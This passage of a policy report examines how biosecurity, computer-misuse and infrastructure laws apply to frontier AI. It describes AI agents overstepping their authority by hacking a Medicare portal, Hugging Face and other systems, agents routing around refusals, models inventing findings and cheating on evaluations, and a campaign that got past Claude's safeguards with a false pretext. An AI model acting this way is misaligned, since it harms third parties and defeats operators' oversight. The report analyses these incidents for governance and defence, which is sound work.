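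The case of the military laboratory would be even harder, because a government that breaks the treaty is unlikely to prosecute its own scientists, and the developer's country can seldom bring them to trial.

### Controls on laboratories, pathogens and exports

Other laws control dangerous organisms regardless of the holder's intent. A US laboratory that wants to keep a listed pathogen must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, have its staff background-checked and accept inspections. Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 and Australia's National Health Security Act 2007 also place security duties on those who hold listed organisms. The duties start when someone holds or wants the organism, so an inspector can act without proving that anyone planned to misuse it.

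In July 2026 the White House added a policy on high-risk life science research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes an article by Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, explaining the policy's principles. Under these principles, some research is too risky to pursue, including dangerous gain-of-function work, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Researchers, institutions and funders must all assess risks and are accountable for reporting them. The policy is aimed at organised research, and people working outside institutions are unlikely to file risk assessments.

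Enforcement also has gaps. The Homeland Security News Wire commentary *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* argues that the United States has stopped suspect material more by luck than by design. Border agents can seize a biological sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Unlicensed laboratories have operated inside the country until someone found them by accident.

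The Australia Group, an informal club of governments chaired by Australia, agrees on export control lists of pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment. Its members then require exporters to get a licence under their own laws. The lists include some technical know-how, so they come closer than the laboratory rules to covering a model's answers. But governments usually exempt published information and basic research, and a model draws heavily on published work. No one appears to have tested whether an answer written for a foreign user could count as an export of controlled know-how. Even if it could, a licensing office would have no practical way to examine millions of conversations one at a time.

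### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies now make DNA to order, so biologists no longer need to start from a sample. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* that researchers built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and that private firms began to look for ways to prevent misuse. A supplier that screens orders compares each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and decides whether to fill, hold or refuse it.

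For most of that time, suppliers screened orders voluntarily. Jason Gammack, who runs such a company, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale. AI developers have the same problem with their safety frameworks.

The United States first tied screening to research funding. Its 2024 framework required recipients of federal life science funding to use suppliers that screen orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The Trump administration ordered a replacement in May 2025 and published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. The replacement takes full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis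 by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job the software has not approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the breach can count against the whole institution.

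That penalty is serious for a university but doesn't affect a person who never had a grant. NTI points out that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells to both grant-funded and private buyers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to. A later administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

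*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the new US policy on synthetic DNA, quotes three American specialists who welcome the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hoped the policy would push suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States and leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen.

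Bills in Congress would go further. S. 3741, introduced in January 2026 and summarised in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, whoever is paying. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, and California's AB 1864 would impose similar duties within the state. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two federal bills and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

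### Screening outside the United States

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require DNA suppliers in the EU to screen orders and customers. It will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Britain's October 2024 screening guidance is voluntary. Australia appears to have no general requirement for suppliers to screen. Its gene technology law licenses work with modified organisms, which happens after the customer has the DNA.

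Britain has recently focused more on research than on rules in this field. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces a laboratory, backed by up to £300 million, that will use AI against biological threats. Hindustan Times reports that £100 million of this comes from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that one of the laboratory's aims is to ensure AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The laboratory may well produce better screening tools, but as a research body it cannot oblige suppliers to use them.

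American rules could have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* casts doubt on relying on one country, because China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis suppliers. The article proposes adding screening to the agenda of the two countries' AI talks, as a narrow measure that each could verify fairly easily.

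The table applies the three questions to these laws.

| Law | Whom it binds | When the duty starts | Who enforces it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons offences | Everyone | When someone develops, acquires or plans a weapon | Police and prosecutors | Developers with no hostile purpose |
| Pathogen and laboratory controls | Holders of listed organisms | Before or when they hold one | Health, agriculture or security authorities | Advice, and laboratories nobody knows about |
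| Export controls | Exporters of listed goods and know-how | Before export | Licensing authorities | Domestic use and most published information |
| US screening policy of 2026 | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want their custom | At purchase | Funding agencies, with NIST testing suppliers | Private buyers, and suppliers that serve only them |
| Britain's screening guidance | Nobody | At the order, if the supplier follows it | Nobody | Any supplier that declines |

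### The developer's choice of safeguards

Apart from the few AI laws that name biological risk, these laws do not specify which questions a developer's model may answer. Anthropic decides much of this itself. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made the model block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. The company still barred work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve medicine or weapons.

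Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Biology blocks are about 40 per cent less frequent than in the previous version, though Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Research organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser limits.

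These may be sensible choices. A filter that blocks students and drug researchers hinders legitimate work, and a company that sees the blocked requests can judge well how to adjust it. But the public bears most of the risk if Anthropic gets the balance wrong, and no biosecurity authority has to approve the change. A competitor could remove its filters altogether without breaking any of the laws in the table.

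Mistakes can also last a long time. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than it would have been with 133 million public chats. A laboratory that lost a listed pathogen would have had to tell the authorities, but biosecurity law places no similar duty on a developer whose filters are off.

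### Whether physical controls are enough

If Wang and colleagues are right that the physical barriers probably hold, governments could regulate pathogens, laboratories and DNA orders instead of the models. This approach has considerable merit because a screening rule works the same way whether the customer consulted a closed American model, a Chinese one or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. It also costs AI developers almost nothing, as ChinaTalk notes, because the burden falls on DNA suppliers.

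The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, reports in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that leaders of American DNA companies signed too. AI executives have an obvious interest in a safeguard that somebody else operates, but the letter does not claim that models are harmless. The Decoder quotes its warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode".

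Physical controls are currently too patchy to rely on alone. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder that also supported the Hong trial. It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting the first goal could still leave nearly a fifth of suppliers not screening, and a malicious customer would look for them. Gammack adds that AI can help to design sequences unlike any in the databases, so the screening software must also improve.

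Physical controls also work better against novices than against trained scientists. A novice has no laboratory, no supplier account and little manual skill, and these remain obstacles whatever help a model provides. A trained scientist at a respectable institute may have the laboratory, the account and the skill. That person's orders look normal, and the customer check confirms that the institute is real. Yet the developers' tests suggest that trained people also gain the most from a model.

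A second layer of protection at the model would help, though less than simple arithmetic implies. Suppose that screening stops a share s of dangerous attempts and the model's safeguards stop a share m. If the two work independently, the share that gets past both is

(1 − s) × (1 − m).

If each safeguard independently stops 80 per cent of attempts, 4 per cent get through both, compared with 20 per cent for either one alone. These numbers are only illustrative, and assuming independence overstates the combined protection, because a scientist who passes the supplier's check might also qualify for a developer's programme for verified researchers. The remaining safeguard is to monitor how people use the model once they have access, as Anthropic did in the cases it reported in September, and only the developer or someone it authorises can do that.

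According to Hindustan Times, RAND's researchers think no single safeguard is enough and favour combining restricted access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. The Strategist calls AI developers the chokepoint for many of these threats, while biosecurity specialists say the same of DNA suppliers. Governments can regulate both. Compulsory screening by DNA suppliers looks like the easier first step, since the industry wants it, the bills exist and it works whichever model a customer used. But it would not give anyone the power to check a developer's tests or filters.

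Gronvall would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. Both would also help in a natural epidemic, and their usefulness does not depend on correctly guessing how much uplift the next model will give.

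## Autonomous cyber offence and the laws that touch it

A model's skill at cyber attack is easier to test than its usefulness to someone making a biological weapon, because evaluators can build a copy of a company's network and see how far an agent gets in attacking a target on it, without a laboratory or any dangerous material. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, first with questions in a chat window and later with whole simulated networks. In these tests a person orders the attack. Agents have also broken into systems that nobody told them to attack, but that is mainly a problem of control.

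### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement by Britain's technology department (DSIT), puts models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks at under 9 per cent in 2023 and about 50 per cent in 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

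Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates this would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

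AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, double the earlier version's success rate. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system on which the earlier version had failed. A rule that required a single test before release could miss a large change like this between versions of a model with the same name.

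Both networks were easier targets than many real ones because the agent started with access, nobody defended them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access.

### How fast the ability doubles

AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the horizon was 16 minutes. If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

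H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would make it about 2.8 times as long after a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make the horizon about 5.9 times as long after a year. Two new models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether the results marked the start of a faster trend.

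The estimates are weakest for long tasks. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few measured human times for those. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI cannot tell from them how much more it could do. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), although it allows up to 100 million in the simulated networks. The lower limit makes models easier to compare but understates their ability.

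The general trend looks more reliable. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, and data on software tasks from METR, the non-profit evaluator, imply 4.2 months. However, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026, so evaluators have to check how a model reached a result before they count it as a success.

### Two models against a hardened network

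AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, and its builders did not deliberately add a way in. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI gave the agents a goal but no other guidance.

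AISI spent five months preparing the test, and a model solved it the first time it was used, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model might do better with a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide.

The test was still easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team responded to the intrusion, and one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. But real networks have weaknesses that Zero Energy lacked, such as neglected old systems. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn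 of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

The security firm Irregular was somewhat more cautious after its own tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a perfect average score on simulated network attacks but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular may use "hardened" more strictly than AISI does. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models' ability to break in may therefore be improving faster than their ability to hide, which would favour organisations that watch their networks closely.

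### Cost, speed and skill

An attempt costs very little. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to The Decoder, a full-length attempt at the 32-step attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers also pay for failed attempts, but at little more than a dollar each, they can afford many.

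Most of the evidence on how AI affects the speed of cyberattacks and the skill they require comes from real attacks. The FBI said in a November 2026 notice, quoted in Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning*, that some intruders using an AI tool called ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It added that the tool lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Good Ancestors cites a 2025 case from Anthropic in which a criminal with only basic coding skills used Claude to produce ransomware and sell it.

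### From the 2025 espionage campaign to ARTEX

In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it believed was the first hacking campaign run largely by an AI system, and linked it to the Chinese government. The attackers targeted about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases, according to Monte Caseros Total's *China está vinculada a "ataques" de piratería impulsados por inteligencia artificial*. They got past the safeguards on Claude, Anthropic's model, by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September, shut it down and told those affected.

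Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Outside security researchers questioned this. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others check its account, and the attackers had relied largely on common hacking tools. Anthropic admitted that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained logins that did not work.

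The complaint about evidence is still fair, because nobody outside Anthropic has seen the full record. The 2026 tests make the claimed degree of autonomy seem more plausible, but a later model's success doesn't prove what an earlier one did. The low success rate also matters, because an agent that invents logins wastes its operator's time. But an operator with thirty targets needs only a few successes.

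By autumn 2026, attackers could download ARTEX, a ready-made penetration-testing program that connects several AI agents to a language model. It is meant for security staff who attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Its original source page disappeared in October after reports of misuse, but copies remain available, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The FBI links ARTEX to the theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions. Microsoft has seen hackers linked to China and North Korea using it, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

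The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and took several applications offline. Its spokesman later confirmed it was an "AI generated cyber campaign", and Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) cites a Politico report that the attackers used ARTEX. On 25 November Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export permit system. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) quotes the government as saying that many of the techniques were well known, but AI helps attackers use them faster.

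Phrases such as "AI-assisted" can describe anything from an agent running the whole attack to a hacker asking a chatbot for help with some code. Neither government body has published enough to show which happened. These cases are good evidence that attackers use AI tools, but weaker evidence that the tools now work without a skilled person.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

A model reaches the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

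In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group approved by OpenAI can use the model's full abilities. AISI's December result resembles the second part of the definition, which suggests OpenAI was right to apply the label when it did.

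OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each of n attempts had the same independent chance of refusal, the probability that at least one would get through is

1 − 0.915ⁿ.

With eight attempts, the probability is about 51 per cent. This exaggerates an ordinary attacker's chances, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers higher risk. Still, the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety when attackers can keep trying, so somebody has to watch for repeated attempts.

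Some people in the industry have suspected that such restrictions are partly marketing. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives* recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman criticised "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests but caused no catastrophe when it launched. That is a reasonable argument against panic in spring 2026, but it is weaker for the Astra models, which solved a network without a planted way in. OpenAI has itself since restricted access.

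OpenAI decided what level of danger counts as critical, how many refusals were enough for release, and who could use the full model. These decisions affect far more people than its customers. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists participants in an earlier restricted programme, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and several large security firms. These are sensible choices, since an attack on them could harm millions of people. But a public authority that chose whom to protect first would normally have to publish its criteria and answer for them, whereas a hospital or foreign bank that OpenAI turns away can only apply again.

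### Computer misuse, infrastructure and product security

The table applies the three questions to the main existing laws. Its last column covers developers whose models someone else uses for an attack.

| Law | Whom it binds | When the duty starts | Who enforces it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse offences | Everyone | When someone attempts or knowingly assists an intrusion | Police and prosecutors | Avoid knowingly helping a crime |
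| Critical infrastructure duties | Operators of essential services | While they run the service | Cyber and sector regulators | Nothing |
| Financial resilience rules | Banks and other regulated firms | While they hold a licence | Financial supervisors | Nothing, unless the financial system depends on it as a supplier |
| Product security rules | Makers and sellers of devices and software | Before sale and while they support the product | Product regulators | At most, keep its own product secure |

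Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Australia's Criminal Code all punish unauthorised access to computers. Under these existing laws, a person who orders an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers commits the offence much as if they had typed the commands themselves.

Section 3A of the British act comes closest to covering the developer. It prohibits supplying a program in the belief that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime. That covers someone who sells hacking software to criminals. The developer of a general-purpose model could argue that most of its customers have lawful aims and that it filters out the rest. No prosecutor appears to have tested that argument in court. The equivalent Australian offence is narrower, because the supplier must intend somebody to use the program for a crime.

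Prosecutors also have to find the attacker. The European Commission declined to say who was behind the October attack, and neither Canada nor Britain has named the people behind theirs. If the culprits work for a foreign government, that government is very unlikely to hand them over for trial. Most recorded criminal use has involved models that developers run themselves, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Investigators can ask those developers for account records, but they have no such company to ask when the attacker used an open-weight model.

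Infrastructure law makes potential targets harder to attack. Australian infrastructure operators already have to manage risks from their suppliers. The government has also consulted on amending the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 so that a minister could restrict a high-risk supplier across a whole sector, a change that Good Ancestors supports. This power could keep an untrustworthy model out of every Australian power station, but it would not stop an outside attacker from using the same model against one.

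Product security rules have a similar limit because they only protect products from intruders. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 bans easily guessed default passwords on connected consumer devices, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to fix security flaws. A model could be fully secure against theft and tampering and still be very good at breaking into other people's systems. Finding that out requires testing the model itself, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on developers to do this testing in any jurisdiction they mapped outside the EU.

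Cyber ability is also hard to separate from the rest of a model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks this ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A law that covered only models designed for hacking would therefore miss the most capable models.

### What British banks have to do

In 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They judged that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and that the models work faster, more cheaply and on a greater scale. They expect the risk to grow as developers release more advanced models.

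The statement says boards should understand the risk well enough to set priorities and pay for them, including replacing systems that their makers no longer support. It also says firms should fix flaws faster and in larger numbers, check the outside software they depend on, limit who can reach their networks, practise recovering from an attack, and consider automated defences that can match the speed of an AI-driven attack.

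The authorities add that they do not intend to introduce new expectations. The advice still matters because it is based on existing rules about operational resilience.

The statement places no duty on the developer whose model creates the risk. The FCA and the Bank cannot tell OpenAI to delay a release, run another test or tighten a filter merely because criminals might use a model to attack British banks. EU and British law let supervisors oversee technology suppliers that the financial system depends on, so a developer could come under supervision if enough banks relied on its model, but not because the model was useful to criminals.

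Other authorities have also focused on potential victims. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to business leaders that serious attacks no longer depended on a few highly skilled criminals, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. She asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and plan for incidents. *Comisia Europeană, vizată de un atac cibernetic asistat de inteligența artificială* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in November the European Central Bank called for closer cooperation against AI-aided attacks.

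### Whether defenders gain as much

A model that can find flaws for attackers can also help a system's owner find them first. Two British government pilots have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to ITPro. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave some of the largest technology companies early access to Mythos so they could fix their software before others had similar tools. On this argument, a law that slowed the models down could leave defenders worse off.

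Defenders have real advantages. They own the system, can inspect its code and can run a model on it for as long as they like. But finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody repairs it, and the repair may mean interrupting a hospital's or a factory's work. Suppose an organisation needs d days to repair a newly published flaw, and attackers need a days to exploit it. If d is larger than a, the organisation is exposed for

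d − a days.

Britain's central monitoring service helped to cut repair times for known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Suppose, for illustration, that AI cuts the time attackers take to exploit such a weakness from 20 days to one. An organisation that sped up its repairs as much as the British government did would reduce its exposure, the gap between those two times, from 30 days to seven. If an organisation still took 50 days, its exposure would rise to 49. AI could therefore help well-run organisations and harm badly run ones. The formula leaves out flaws that attackers discover before anyone has published them.

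The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours and to disconnect from the internet any systems they cannot maintain. It also proposes a "Cyber Shield", in which some AI agents look for weaknesses and others respond to attacks. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asks what will happen to the findings if nobody has time to act on them. Rik Ferguson of the security firm Forescout warns that an automated response in a hospital or a factory could be as disruptive as the attack. Both like the general idea, but their objections concern staff and judgement, and a better model would not provide either.

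These limits strengthen the case for restricting access at first. If defenders need time to make repairs, a developer can let them use a model before the public does. However, filters strict enough to stop attackers also obstruct honest security researchers, and every organisation without early access has to wait. A legal duty could require a developer to test the model and justify its access rules without forbidding defensive use, so the benefit to defenders bears more on how to design the duty than on whether to have one.

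The head start is short because the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level of cyber ability during 2027. A large bank with early access can spend the months until then on repairs, but a small hospital outside the programme faces the same deadline without the model, and may not have the staff to use one.

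## Loss of control and the laws that touch it

In most of the attacks described so far, a person chose the target. In 2026, however, agents repeatedly exceeded their authority by breaking into computers nobody had told them to attack. Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition, which also affects when a legal duty would start.

### Exceeding authority and escaping control

When an AI agent exceeds its authority, its operator can usually stop it, revoke its access and repair the damage. After a loss of control, none of these steps works reliably.

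Published definitions of loss of control differ in scope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases that are impossible or extremely costly to reverse, while Good Ancestors' survey also included models that get round the measures containing them. OpenAI prefers the word "misalignment". According to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the company's new disclosure framework applies the word to models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight.

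If an agent escaped from a test environment, attacked a company and stopped when somebody shut it down, the safety report would not count this as loss of control. Good Ancestors' wording probably would, because the agent got around its containment, and OpenAI would call it misalignment. People may therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether control has already been lost.

A legal duty concerning loss of control could reasonably start when a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer. An investigator can establish whether that happened without first settling why the model did it. A duty that started only once control was beyond recovery would be useless, because nobody could then do much about it, while one that started with every departure from instructions would cover minor errors such as formatting a table incorrectly.

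### The Medicare statistics portal

During an internal test on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the question was about spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a flaw in the portal that let it read parts of internal files and create a small test file on the server. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had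 reached patient records or set up continuing access.

Nobody at OpenAI or in the government noticed at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.

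On 18 September a briefing for the responsible minister called the breach "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it only the next day. OpenAI had taken nearly eight weeks to discover the access and another four to report it, and the report then took nine days to reach the government's AI specialists.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data had not been behind "a particularly high fence" and that nobody had asked the agent to climb it. He also called the agent's contact with three other government sites "entirely normal", according to Information Age's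 *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

That reassurance was premature. According to TechRadar, OpenAI later disclosed that agents had retrieved configuration information and aggregate survey figures from a Victorian health reporting system. Another agent had worked out details that were not meant to be public about a New South Wales fire history database.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He called the company's response "not good enough" and said it had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. OpenAI had earlier said it spent the four-week delay "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. A company does need to check before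 it reports that its own model broke into a system, but the flaw remained open while OpenAI checked, and Services Australia could have closed it within hours of a phone call.

The government had meanwhile ordered a Rapid Review. The Prime Minister's department ran it with several other agencies, including Services Australia, which was itself under examination. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations, including that the government consider compulsory incident reporting and an offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. The government did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders cannot check what the review concluded about existing law.

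### Hugging Face and the British test runs

The July break-in at Hugging Face was much larger. OpenAI was testing models' cyber skills without their usual safeguards. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, the attack had gone on for days and OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

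An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 were directly involved in the attack, according to the Chartered Governance Institute's *New report on AI hack raise serious governance questions*. Early accounts had described one overzealous agent. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, MyJoyOnline reports. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" to the industry. It paused some training, reviewed past runs, and found the Medicare access and other incidents. By late September, the company had notified dozens of third parties.

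The UK AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in its own cyber tests, where the nineteen unsanctioned actions that Schwab and colleagues mention took place in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. That figure cannot be applied to an office assistant that books meetings, because the institute was testing agents on attack tasks. The affected runs averaged nearly two such actions each, which may mean that a single weakness in the set-up allowed several of them.

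### Early warning or engineering failure

Some people see these incidents as early signs of a real loss of control. They point out that when the Medicare agent met a refusal, it looked for another way to finish the task. Training rewards agents for finishing tasks, so this tendency may well persist in later models, and a more capable agent will find more ways around obstacles. At some point the obstacle might be an operator trying to end the run. An agent that treated a shutdown as another obstacle to completing its work would be dangerous even if it did not hate people or want freedom.

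ControlAI, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, described the Medicare breach as an agent "autonomously choosing to hack into a government", according to Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026). The article also reports that Transluce, a research lab, found earlier attempts by OpenAI's models in May, including a failed one on a university's digital library. Attempts on several targets over several months are harder to dismiss as a single accident.

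Others see poor engineering. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said that OpenAI could easily have stopped the hacks, for instance by disconnecting the computer from the internet. In the same article, Dana McKay of RMIT University called the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous, because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. Anthropic called its own three break-ins an "operational failure", according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

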